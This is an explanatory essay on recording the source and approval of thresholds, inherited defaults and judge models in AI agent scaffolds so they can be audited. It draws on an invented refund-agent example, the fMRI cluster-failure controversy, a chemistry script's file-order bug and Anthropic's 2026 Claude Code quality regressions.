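# Recording where the evaluative criteria in AI agent scaffolds come from, so that they can be audited later

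## What an auditor needs to know about an agent system's criteria

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text, so other software has to pass it the user's request, execute its tool calls and feed the results back. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calls this software the agent scaffolding, which is usually shortened to "scaffold".

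An evaluative criterion is any setting in the scaffold that determines how the system judges or selects. Examples include the score at which an answer counts as good enough, the rule that sends a request to a particular model, and the wording of a grading prompt. The team that deploys an agent writes some of its criteria and inherits others, often without noticing, from a library, a vendor's template or an older project.

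An audit is a formal review, internal or external, of whether a system or organisation follows the rules and policies that apply to it. An audit of an agent system may well start months after the event, when a customer complains or a regulator asks. By then the auditor depends on provenance, a record of what something derives from, what process produced it and who was responsible. W3C PROV, a web standard for such records, has the same three elements. Scientists and archivists have long kept provenance for datasets and documents, but it is less clear how far the same methods work for the criteria in a scaffold once the system is in use and its settings keep changing.

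### What belongs to the scaffold

Papers use "scaffold" and "harness" differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a "harness" that runs the loop of planning and acting, and a "scaffold" that adds access to particular tools and services. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use "harness" for the whole layer around the model, which they sort into eight parts. They found a related split, between what developers assemble beforehand and what executes it, hard to maintain because running agents keep reassembling their own prompts and tool lists. The wide sense is more useful for an audit, whichever word is used, because a threshold can be on either side of these splits. "Scaffold" in this sense covers the prompts, tools, control loop, checks and permissions around the model. *Inside the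 Scaffold* (2026) argues that such code increasingly determines how a coding agent behaves and what mistakes it makes.

The scaffold includes the choice of model but not the model's weights, and Gertler and colleagues want any description of the software around a model to give the model's version.

### An invented example: the refund system

In this invented example, an online shop uses agents to settle small refund claims. A router reads each claim and picks either a cheap model or a strong one. A worker agent running on that model looks up the order and drafts a decision. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the draft fits the shop's refund policy. If a draft in the customer's favour scores 0.7 or above, the system pays. Any draft that scores below 0.7 goes back to the worker for one more attempt, and if that also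 scores below 0.7, a human clerk takes the case.

Nobody at the shop chose 0.7. It is the default in the grading library the team installed, and it applies because the team's code doesn't specify a number. That makes it an inherited default, a value in force because a library, template or vendor set it and nobody on the deploying team decided on it. The finance department would normally review a rule about when to pay out money, but this one came with a software package.

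Real libraries have defaults of the same kind. According to *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for the widely used testing library DeepEval, a metric succeeds when its score reaches the threshold, which is 0.5 unless the user changes it. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, which documents a similar tool, gives 0.5 as the default for four of its metrics. With Promptfoo's general-purpose grader, if no threshold is set, the judge's explicit verdict of pass or fail decides the result, and if the judge returns only a number, any score above zero passes. A draft that the judge marks as a pass with a score of 0 therefore passes, but it fails once somebody sets the threshold to 1. An empty threshold field is thus also a criterion, and it may be much more lenient than a reader of the file would guess. The libraries' developers could not have known what a pass would trigger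 in someone else's product.

### How one value comes to apply

Four layers can supply the threshold in the refund system. A value in a higher layer replaces any value below it.

| Layer, lowest first | Where it sits | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Library default | Source code of the grading library | 0.7 |
| Template | Project file copied from a vendor's starter kit | A line with 0.8, behind a comment mark and so without effect |
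| Environment setting | A variable on each server | 0.8 on the test server, nothing on the live server |
| Run-time override | The command that starts a batch of claims | Usually nothing; 0.6 for one batch on a Friday evening, to clear a backlog |

On the live server, the start command, server variables and template normally set no threshold, so the software uses the library's default of 0.7. The same code runs at 0.8 on the test server, and the Friday batch ran at 0.6. These resolved values are part of the effective configuration, which is everything that applied in a given run after the software had worked through all defaults and overrides. A draft that scores 0.72 leads to a payment on the live server but goes back to the worker on the test server. A draft that scores 0.65 leads to a payment only in the Friday batch.

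An auditor cannot determine the applied value from any one of these places. The template, the file people are most likely to open, shows 0.8. The library's source code contains the right number, but only in the version that was running at the time, and it doesn't show whether a higher layer replaced that number. The server may be gone, and the Friday command may survive only in one engineer's terminal history. Even with all four, the auditor needs to know their order of precedence, which is itself set in code. The hardest part may be proving that the three layers above the library were empty that day, since 0.7 applied only if they were.

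If the library's next release raises its default to 0.75 and the shop's installation picks up new releases automatically, drafts that score 0.72 will stop leading to payment, even though no file that the team wrote has changed.

Real tools resolve settings in a similar way. Pydantic's *Settings Management*, the guide to a Python library for loading settings, describes an order in which values passed directly in code override environment variables, which override defaults. Developers can change this order in code. The library can also load values from a directory of secret files. If that directory is missing, the library only issues a warning, and fields with defaults fall back to them.

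Anthropic documents a longer order of precedence for Claude Code, its coding agent. Settings that an organisation imposes come first, followed by command-line settings, the user's personal file for the project, the team's shared project file, and the user's general file. A run-time override therefore takes precedence over every file except the organisation's policy, though for a few security settings a stricter value from a lower level applies even over that policy. Environment variables have no fixed place in the order. One variable that names a model overrides the model setting in any file, while another with a very similar name applies only when no file sets a model. Most lists merge across files, so the full list of actions that the agent may take without asking can be missing from every individual file.

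An auditor who reviews an agent's system prompt may be reading text that the model never receives. In the agent configuration of *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, an instructions field takes priority over the system prompt, which takes priority over the agent's description, and global defaults come last.

An auditor also needs to know when settings changed, because a copy from the start of a run may be out of date by the end. *EffGen* (2026) presents a framework for agents built on small models. The framework lets operators layer a separate settings file for development, testing or production over a shared base file, and it applies changes to a long-running agent without a restart. Claude Code also reloads most settings edits during a session.

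Some programs can show where a value came from. The version-control program Git has options that print each configuration value with its source file and that file's scope, such as one project or the whole user account. Claude Code's status screen lists the settings files it has read but doesn't match them to individual settings, although the startup header does name the file when the project or organisation has set the model. Git's output is close to what an auditor wants, but it shows the configuration at the time of the query, so someone has to save it with each run for it to be useful six months later.

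### Four questions, asked months later

Suppose the shop paid a claim on 3 March after a score of 0.72, and an auditor reviews the case in September. The auditor has four questions to ask about the threshold.

1. What value was in force? On the live server that day it was 0.7.
2. Where did it come from? It came from the grading library's default, in whichever version the server was running.
3. Who approved it, and why? Nobody did. An engineer may have approved installing the library, which is a different decision.
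4. Did it affect this outcome? Would the shop have kept its money under another threshold?

Unless someone recorded the value, its source and its approval at the time, and linked them to this claim, the auditor has to reconstruct them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what investigators of a deployed system need to find: the model version live at the time, the active prompts and generation settings, the approvals that governed the release, and any emergency fixes and who authorised them. In many organisations, according to the paper, this information is in experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. The difficulty is therefore often in joining existing records into one timeline.

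An auditor needs to distinguish a value that nobody approved from one whose approval nobody recorded. If a log entry gives the library and its version as the source of 0.7 and leaves the approver field empty, that is evidence that the shop never made a decision. Without an entry, the auditor cannot tell whether a manager chose the number in a meeting or nobody looked at it. The reason for a value is even easier to lose. Many systems for tracking changes record who made an edit, but a name doesn't explain why 0.7 seemed right.

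An auditor needs a rerun or an experiment, not just records, to tell whether the threshold affected the outcome. The draft scored 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.8. At 0.8 the draft would have gone back to the worker, and the second attempt might have scored 0.85, so the shop might still have paid. For a prompt or a routing rule, there are no such numbers to compare, and nobody knows what the strong model would have drafted until somebody runs it. One rerun is rarely enough, because language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor has to compare rates over many runs with the old setting and the new. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposal, writing that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". Good records still matter because a rerun requires the original claim, the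 prompts and the exact versions, but it also requires a model that the provider may have withdrawn.

### Which criteria to log

A scaffold can have hundreds of settings, and most of them, like Claude Code's setting for showing tips while the user waits, don't matter to an auditor. A workable test for the ones that do is whether a different value could have changed which outputs were accepted or where the work was sent, and six kinds of setting meet it.

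| Criterion | In the refund system | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Payment at 0.7 or above | Someone edits a variable on one server, outside version control |
| Prompt | The worker's instructions and the grading prompt | Text in a higher-priority field replaces the text that people reviewed |
| Routing rule | Cheap or strong model | A fallback sends claims to the cheap model whenever the strong one is busy |
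| Inherited default | The library's 0.7 | An upgrade brings a new number and no team file changes |
| Stopping and retry rules | One more attempt after a low score | An extra attempt gives weak drafts another chance at the same threshold |
| Judge model version | The model that scores the drafts | The provider updates the model behind an unchanged name |

Stopping rules are easy to overlook because they look like implementation details. Gertler and colleagues, working from Claude Code's documentation, list a default limit of 120 seconds on a shell command, which a user can raise to 600. A test suite that takes three minutes will be cut off under the default limit but finish under the 600-second one, and the agent may accept or discard its own work depending on which happens.

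The judge is the criterion most likely to change without anyone intending it. Promptfoo picks its default judge from the credentials available in the environment, so an engineer who adds a key for another provider can change the judge by accident. If nobody names a judge, a setting meant to choose the model under test can also supply the judge, and the model then grades its own answers. In DeepEval, a single command run outside the program's code switches every metric from a language-model judge to a different kind of scoring model. A score of 0.7 from one judge need not mean the same as 0.7 from another, so if a log records the threshold but not the judge's version, an auditor cannot tell from it how strict the evaluation was on a given date.

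## Unrecorded defaults and thresholds in computational science

Long before AI agents, researchers were accepting and rejecting results using numbers that came with their software. One criterion in brain imaging and another in chemistry turned out to be faulty years after researchers had started relying on them, and someone then had to work out which published results were affected. The brain-imaging criterion was a statistical threshold for which two of the three major programs had different defaults and the third had none. The chemistry criterion was the order in which a computer lists the files in a folder, which few users would have thought of as a setting.

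### A threshold in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, often tens of thousands of them, and the analysis runs a statistical test on each. With 40,000 voxels and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, about 2,000 voxels would appear active by luck. Researchers therefore correct for the number of tests, usually aiming for a familywise error rate of 5%. This means that when there is no real effect to detect, only one analysis in twenty should report any finding.

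Correcting voxel by voxel limits false positives but misses many real effects, so most studies look for clusters instead. The software first keeps every voxel whose p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no effect) falls below a cutoff, the cluster-defining threshold. It then reports groups of neighbouring surviving voxels that are larger than chance would produce. A cutoff of 0.01 keeps more voxels than a cutoff of 0.001, which makes chance clusters larger, so the software has to calculate the minimum size a cluster must reach to be reported. If that minimum is too small, the software reports noise as a finding.

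Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this calculation in the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of healthy people resting in the scanner and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task on an invented schedule. Since there was no task, any significant cluster was a false positive. An earlier version of the study, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, details the procedure. The researchers drew random groups, for example ten people against ten, and ran 1,000 analyses for every combination of cluster-defining threshold, amount of image blurring, invented schedule, group size and type of test. The error rate for a combination was the share of its 1,000 analyses that found at least one significant cluster. The 2016 study ran 3 million analyses in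 all.

With a threshold of 0.01, the packages' standard methods produced false positives far more often than the nominal 5%. The highest rate was 60% in the 2015 version and 70% in the published one. Rates were much lower with a threshold of 0.001, but still "almost always above 5%", as Nichols wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). The researchers also tried a permutation test, which reshuffles the data thousands of times to estimate what chance would produce in that dataset. Its false positive rate stayed near 5% in comparisons of two groups at either threshold.

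The main cause seems to have been the assumption, built into the packages, that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so noise forms larger clumps than this assumption implies. The difference matters most at a loose threshold, where clusters are wide.

The cluster-defining threshold affected the error rate more than any other setting in the test, and its default varied across packages. The table combines the defaults that Eklund and colleagues listed with counts that Nichols published for studies from 2010 and 2011.

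| Package | Default threshold | Studies that used 0.01 | Studies that used 0.001 | Default blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 20 of 298 | 206 of 298 | 8 mm |
| FSL | 0.01 | 44 of 68 | 11 of 68 | 5 mm |
| AFNI | None | 9 of 57 | 13 of 57 | 4 mm |

About two thirds of SPM users and two thirds of FSL users ran their analyses at their package's default threshold. Some may have chosen it on its merits; we can't tell from the counts. But if a laboratory picked FSL because a colleague already knew the software, it also got a threshold ten times as loose as SPM's unless somebody changed it. That threshold would be an inherited default in the same sense as the refund shop's 0.7.

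The packages also differed in less visible ways. In the runs by Eklund and colleagues, AFNI treated two voxels as neighbours only if they shared a face, which gives each voxel 6 neighbours. SPM also counted voxels that shared an edge (18 neighbours), and FSL counted those that shared an edge or a corner (26). *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that this difference alone typically changes a cluster's volume by 5 to 20%. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed to another setting, the resolution to which the software resamples the images before the group analysis. They wrote that the standard calculation depends heavily on this resolution, and that Eklund and colleagues, whose study was about the effects of software settings, had used the default of 2 mm without discussing it.

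### The AFNI bug and the replies from the software's authors

While testing the packages, Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, an AFNI program that works out the required cluster size by simulation. The program fills a grid with random noise, blurs it to match the real data, rescales it to a standard variance, applies the cluster-defining threshold and records the sizes of the resulting clusters. Near the edges of the grid, the blurring averaged in zeros from outside, which weakened the noise there and distorted the rescaling. Large chance clusters then looked rarer than they are, so the program set the required size too low. In one example from the 2015 paper, fixing the bug raised the required cluster size by 15%.

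Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, fixed the bug in May 2015. The entry they quote from their public change log classifies the change as "MINOR" and describes it as eliminating edge effects of smoothing. A user who read the log would have learned that the program had changed and when, but not that older results were biased towards false positives.

To measure the bug's effect, Cox and colleagues reran part of the experiment with the old and new programs. The bug had added at most 3 to 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.01, and 1 to 2 points at 0.001. They also objected to the phrase "up to 70%", because that figure was the worst of more than 3,000 simulation results and did not come from AFNI. They noted that the permutation test's error rate, described the same way, was up to 40%. Typical rates for the standard methods were 15 to 40% at 0.01 and 5 to 15%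 at 0.001. In a shorter letter to the journal, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist".

Their comparison is good evidence of how much the bug affected the results, because it changed one program and kept the rest of the analysis the same. It gives little support to the looser threshold. They described the AFNI results at 0.01 as "still far too high" even with the bug fixed, and they went on to replace the bell-curve assumption and add a permutation method.

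*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2016), written by developers of SPM, argues instead that the standard method fails "when, and only when" the threshold is too loose, and that specialists had long known this. The underlying theory uses approximations that hold only for strict thresholds. Flandin and Friston repeated the two-group comparison at a threshold of 0.001, with voxels close to their original size, and found acceptable error rates. They also criticised using one invented schedule for every person in a group, since any drift common to the scans could then be mistaken for a response to the task.

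Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, answered this with new analyses in which the schedule differed from person to person. The error rates were, if anything, worse. Tests on a single group were harder for them to address, because the permutation test had also produced too many false positives in some data. They traced these to artefacts, including signals from large veins. The error rate came down to 5% only after they cleaned the data and, for one site, retrained the cleaning software.

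So the dispute was largely about how to summarise the results, and nobody in it defended the standard methods at a threshold of 0.01. Flandin and Friston's defence makes recording the threshold more important, because if the method is sound at 0.001 and unsound at 0.01, a reader has to know which threshold a paper used.

### Counting the affected papers and finding them

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies. This was roughly the number of fMRI papers in existence, and newspapers repeated it. Nichols regretted the figure and published a rough calculation to replace it:

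- About 40,000 papers mentioned fMRI in the title or abstract, and 80% of them contained original data.
- Of those, 59% corrected for multiple tests, and 79% of the corrected studies used clusters. That leaves about 15,000 papers.
- Of those, 24% used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which gives about 3,600 papers. Nichols rounded this to 3,500.

The same arithmetic gave 13,000 papers with no correction for multiple comparisons. The bug and the bell-curve assumption did not affect these papers, which had never controlled the error. The journal at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues revised the estimate to about 2,500 out of 23,000 fMRI publications.

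These figures come from multiplying survey percentages, and they don't identify any affected papers. To list the estimated 3,500, someone would have to open each candidate paper and find its threshold, which is possible only if the paper reports it.

Joshua Carp, then a graduate student at the University of Michigan, had already checked how much authors wrote down, in a survey described in *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail* (Jarrett, 2012). He took a random sample of 241 fMRI papers from 68 journals and looked for 179 methodological decisions in each, including in any supplementary files. The 59% in Nichols's calculation comes from this sample. Nearly a third of the papers that reported a correction for multiple tests didn't name the method, so a reader couldn't tell whether the correction used clusters, let alone at what threshold. Only 21.6% gave their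 criteria for discarding data because of head movement. Carp counted 207 different combinations of analysis techniques in the 241 papers, so a reader couldn't fill a gap by assuming the usual methods.

Other surveys also found incomplete reporting. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* scored 100 papers from 2010 and 2011 against an 83-item checklist, and the median paper reported 51% of the items. Reporting of the threshold itself was more complete. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017, and 21 of the 270 that used clusters gave no cluster-defining threshold.

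Defaults are probably the values authors are least likely to report, because people write down their decisions and keeping a default doesn't feel like one. Yeung's survey offers weak evidence of this, since five papers failed to name their statistical method and all five had used FSL. If a paper names FSL but gives no threshold, a guess of 0.01 would be right about two times in three, going by Nichols's counts. A guess would be less reliable for AFNI, which had no default. Only 24 of 57 AFNI studies used the most common value, 0.005.

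A published warning did not quickly change practice, either. In Yeung's sample, 23.1% of FSL studies used a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, against about 20% in the earlier survey. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, only a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, so many of the analyses must have been done before the warning. Still, every new user was getting the software's default, including those who had not read about the warning.

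Yeung also found one paper with a threshold of 0.0125 and noted that such unconventional numbers can look as if someone adjusted the threshold until a desired cluster appeared. There may have been an innocent reason, which the paper could have explained in a sentence. Carp's companion paper, *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (2012), recommends that researchers explain why they chose their methods as well as describe them.

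Even a complete list of the papers that used 0.01 would not show which ones are wrong. A strong effect may well survive a better analysis, while a cluster that only just reached significance may not. Reanalysis could distinguish these cases, but it requires the original data, and as Eklund and colleagues wrote in 2018, researchers have archived and shared so little of it that "we will mostly never know". Even a successful reanalysis would not settle whether an effect is real, because a real effect could lose significance and a fluke could keep it.

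### File order in a chemistry script

In 2019 Jayanti Bhandari Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi were trying to determine the structure of leptazolines, compounds they had isolated from cyanobacteria. They used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures a "chemical shift" for atoms in a molecule. Chemists compare the measured shifts with those calculated for each candidate structure and choose the candidate that fits best. Chemistry World reported that each leptazoline has eight possible spatial arrangements, which NMR can barely distinguish.

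When the team repeated its own calculation, it got different shifts on different computers. According to ChemistryViews, the team traced this to the "Willoughby–Hoye" scripts, a set of small Python programs that accompany a widely used 2014 guide to such calculations.

1. A flexible molecule can take several shapes. For each shape, the chemist runs quantum-chemical calculations that leave two kinds of output file, one for the shape's energy and one for the magnetic properties that determine its shifts.
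2. The script asks Python for all the files of each kind, using a function called "glob". The function returns them in whatever order the operating system supplies.
3. The script pairs the files by position, so the first energy file goes with the first magnetic file, the second with the second, and so on.
4. From the energies it works out how common each shape is, and it uses these proportions as weights to average the shifts.

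The script pairs the files correctly if the operating system lists both kinds in the same order. Otherwise, it weights the shifts of one shape by the energy of another. Suppose that shapes A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the molecules and have shifts of 170, 175 and 180 for some atom. The correct average is 172.0. If the script reads the magnetic files in the order B, A, C, it calculates 0.7 × 175 + 0.2 × 170 + 0.1 × 180 = 174.5. It doesn't stop with an error, because it has found the expected number of files and each one is valid.

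According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, the team's tests gave the correct value of 173.2 on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, 172.7 on the later macOS Mojave, and 172.4 on Ubuntu 16, a version of Linux. Differences of 0.5 and 0.8 are small, but candidates that NMR can barely distinguish also differ by small amounts. In a simple repair, the amended script now sorts the files itself and warns the user about possible problems. Its header dates the original to August 2013 and the correction of the sorting to August 2019 (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019, *nmr-data_compilation.py*).

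The script didn't set a file order, so the operating system supplied one, much as the grading library supplied the refund shop's threshold. A careful engineer might think to log a threshold, but hardly anyone would think to record the order of files in a folder as a setting of a chemical analysis.

Chemistry World put the number of papers in question at more than 150. Authors seldom state their operating system, as ChemistryViews noted, so nobody could pick out the affected papers by reading them. *A Cautionary Tale* (Edmon 2019), a notice from Harvard's research computing service, therefore had to advise any chemist who had ever used the scripts to verify their results again with the corrected version. If each paper had named its operating system, those who had worked on Windows 10 could probably have skipped this check. Linux users could not have been so sure, because the sort order on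 Linux depends on how each machine is configured. A list of which file the script paired with which would have settled the matter on any system, and the script could easily have printed one.

### Code that crashes and code that gives a different answer

A common remedy for poor reporting is to publish the code. The Willoughby–Hoye scripts were public and everyone who used them had the same code, but the environment it ran in (the operating system, language version and installed libraries) differed.

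Large-scale attempts to rerun published code show how often the environment is missing. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tested code written in the statistical language R from the Harvard Dataverse, a repository where researchers deposit the data and programs behind their papers. When run in a clean environment, 74% of the R files crashed. After an automatic procedure had repaired some common coding errors, 56% still crashed. The repairs therefore removed about a quarter of the crashes, and the rest needed more than a general-purpose fix.

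In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) applied a similar automated approach to Jupyter notebooks, documents that hold code, explanatory text and the code's output. They collected notebooks belonging to papers in PubMed Central, a large biomedical literature archive, and recorded which ones ran and what errors the others produced. One of their themes is "dependency decay", in which code stops working as the libraries it relies on change or disappear. Notebooks suit this kind of study because they contain the original output, which researchers can compare with the output of a rerun.

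That comparison matters because a program that runs to the end may still give a different answer. In a test that counts only crashes, the Willoughby–Hoye scripts would pass on Ubuntu 16 while returning the wrong shift. In the test of R files, 44% ran after cleaning, so at most 44% reproduced their original results, and the true share may be much lower. A crash also does not show that the original result was wrong. The program presumably ran on the author's computer and fails elsewhere because some part of that computer's setup is missing.

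A changed default in a library is more worrying for an auditor than a missing library. A missing library stops the program with an error message that identifies it, but a program with a changed default runs normally, so nobody has a reason to check.

### Rerunning a result and explaining it

A rerun shows whether a result repeats, but explaining the result requires identifying which setting or step produced it. The chemists in Hawaiʻi learned from a rerun that two computers gave different results. They found the reason only by examining how the script handled its files and running it on several systems. If they had used Ubuntu 16 both times, both runs might have returned 172.4, which would have looked like confirmation.

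Eklund and colleagues also had to do separate work to explain the high error rates found in the 2 million analyses of the 2015 version. They measured how noise in real scans correlates over distance and compared the curve with the one that the packages assumed. They then used FSL to analyse data from people who had performed actual tasks, running each analysis twice and changing only the method for calculating the significance of clusters. In one dataset, on the processing of words and objects, a cluster had a p-value of 0.018 with the standard method and 0.249 with the permutation test, so a researcher would have reported a finding only with the standard method. For that cluster, the comparison answers the auditor's question of whether a criterion affected the outcome, but it was possible only because someone had placed the raw data in an open archive.

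A record of settings can't reveal a fault, but once someone has found one, it can let people look up the affected results instead of searching for them. Suppose every published brain map had included its threshold and the name and version of the program that set its cluster size. As soon as the AFNI team confirmed the bug, anyone could have listed the maps made with 3dClustSim before May 2015 and picked out those with a threshold of 0.01, where the bug did the most harm. The reanalysis could have started with clusters that barely reached significance.

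The record has to exist before anyone knows which values will matter. File order and the handling of zeros at the edge of a simulated brain could both change which results people accepted, yet neither would have occurred to someone listing settings in 2013. A list of known criteria therefore needs to be supplemented with the exact version of every program and library or, better, a saved copy of the whole environment. Either preserves the values that nobody thought to list. These values won't be easy to find, but a later investigator who knows what to look for can recover them.

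### Where the comparison with agents fails

In both cases the investigators could bring the old system back. The AFNI team measured the effect of the bug by running the old program next to the new one, and kept the old behaviour available as an option. The chemists could install Ubuntu 16. But an agent often depends on a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the customer has no copy. Suppose a judge model turns out to have been too lenient in March and the provider has since withdrawn it. If the shop logged the judge's version, it can list the payments the judge approved, but it can't run the judge again to measure how lenient it was. If the provider changed the model without changing its name, the list is unreliable too, because the log records both versions under the same name.

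The faulty chemistry script also returned the same wrong number every time on a given machine, so a single discrepancy proved that something was wrong. With an agent, a discrepancy between two runs may be due to chance. Some scientific software is random too. For example, a permutation test draws its reshufflings at random, so its p-values vary slightly between runs, which Flandin and Friston count as a disadvantage. But a researcher can save the random seed and repeat the draws exactly on the same software, while a customer of a hosted model usually lacks that control.

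An auditor who compares rates instead, as Eklund and colleagues did, needs many runs. For 1,000 analyses with a true error rate of 5%, Cox and colleagues give a 95% interval of 3.65% to 6.35% for the measured rate. A test on 1,000 claims could therefore miss a new default that raised the refund shop's rate of wrong payments from 5% to 6%.

Testing on data with a known answer does carry over to agents. The shop could write several thousand refund claims that its policy plainly forbids, send them through the system and count how many the judge scores at 0.7 or above. The finance department would learn more about the threshold from that count than from the number 0.7. The shop would have to run the test while the judge is still available, which it may not be by September, and store the result with the judge's version.

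## Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The faults in the brain-imaging and chemistry software went unnoticed for years. By contrast, users began complaining soon after the first of three damaging changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic had the code and its full history, but still took until late April to undo all three changes. Its postmortem followed on 23 April. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* places all three changes in the scaffold and none in the models.

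**Reasoning effort.** On 4 March the team lowered Claude Code's default effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. More thinking usually improves the output but takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. At high effort Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest large model, sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. The team explained the new default in a dialog and later added notices about it, but most users left it at medium. After more complaints Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and, by its own account, reversed it on 7 April.

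**Old reasoning.** Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of a recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, and delete it after a period of inactivity. Since a user who returns after an hour has lost that saving anyway, the team decided to trim old reasoning at that point to make the restart cheaper. It released the change on 26 March with a bug:

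1. A session sat idle for more than an hour, and the program set an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning.
2. The next request carried that instruction, as intended.
3. The program never removed the instruction, so every later request in the session carried it too.
4. If the user wrote while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, the message started a new turn, and the model lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

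The agent kept working with less and less memory of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing their temporary copy, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about allowances running out too fast. The team fixed the bug on 10 April.

**Length limit.** On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to the system prompt to shorten its output. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

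### One timeline

The table combines the postmortem's dates with two other official records. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the 7 April release restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who pay by use or through a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) records that subscribers to the individual plans, Pro and Max, got it back that week. That second release was version 2.1.117, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April.

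| Dates in 2026 | Medium effort by default (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6) | Reasoning lost after an idle hour (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6) | Length limit (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | Pro and Max only | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | Pro and Max only | No | No |
| 16–19 April | Pro and Max only | No | Yes |
| 20–21 April | Pro and Max only | No | No |

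Three hypothetical users show why the problems looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". A Team subscriber who opens a new session for every task gets worse results from 4 March and better ones from 7 April. A colleague who leaves sessions open overnight also gets worse results from 4 March, has more trouble from 26 March, and still has some until 10 April. A Max subscriber who manually set the effort to high and always starts a new session notices no problem until 16 April. Their complaints differ in date and symptom, so a support team that pooled them would find no single day on which the product got worse.

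Overlapping changes can also mislead someone who tests a correct explanation. If the colleague had suspected the effort setting and increased it on 1 April, the agent would still have forgotten its reasoning in any session left idle, and the colleague could easily have concluded that effort was not the problem.

### Why internal use and evaluations missed the changes

In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort scored slightly lower on intelligence and was much faster on most tasks. The team accepted that tradeoff but misjudged how much users would mind. If the unofficial *source dump of claude code* is genuine, the default for employees stayed at high, so they may not have felt the difference.

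The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic described as a corner case, but some customers use such sessions often. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), he estimated that he did more of his prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

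Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, run only inside Anthropic, concerned how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The team tested the length limit internally for several weeks and saw no drop in any of the evaluations it ran. A broader set later showed that those evaluations were too narrow.

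### What a record would have supplied for each change

A record of the effort default would have given its value, its date, and the versions and customers it applied to. Anthropic published some of this at the time. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, a copy of the 4 March release notes, lists medium effort as the new default for Max and Team subscribers on Opus 4.6. But the postmortem adds Sonnet 4.6, and the 7 April changelog entry records a change back from medium for Enterprise customers, whom the March notes never mention. The end date is even less certain. The user arknill, in *claude code thinking token blind spot*, counted 48 days of medium effort for Pro and Max, but the postmortem's dates give 34. If arknill's count is right, an auditor who relied on the postmortem would wrongly put a Pro customer's session of 15 April at high effort, unless the customer had chosen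 high.

The customer's own files would not have shown the effort level if the customer had never chosen one, because the value was then an inherited default, like the refund shop's 0.7. The useful record is the level actually applied, saved with each request, which claudekit lists among the additions to Claude Code's usage data in version 2.1.117. Recording the level as a number is safer than recording it as a label. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, gave the value behind "medium" as 85, and if the log held only the word, an auditor could not detect a later change to that number.

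One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent was reading less before it edited and reasoning less deeply, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Replying to a similar analysis by a user, bcherny pointed out that a February change had hidden the model's thinking from the screen and also kept it out of the transcripts stored on users' machines. The model was still thinking, he wrote, but anyone who measured its thinking from those files could mistake the missing text for a lack of thinking.

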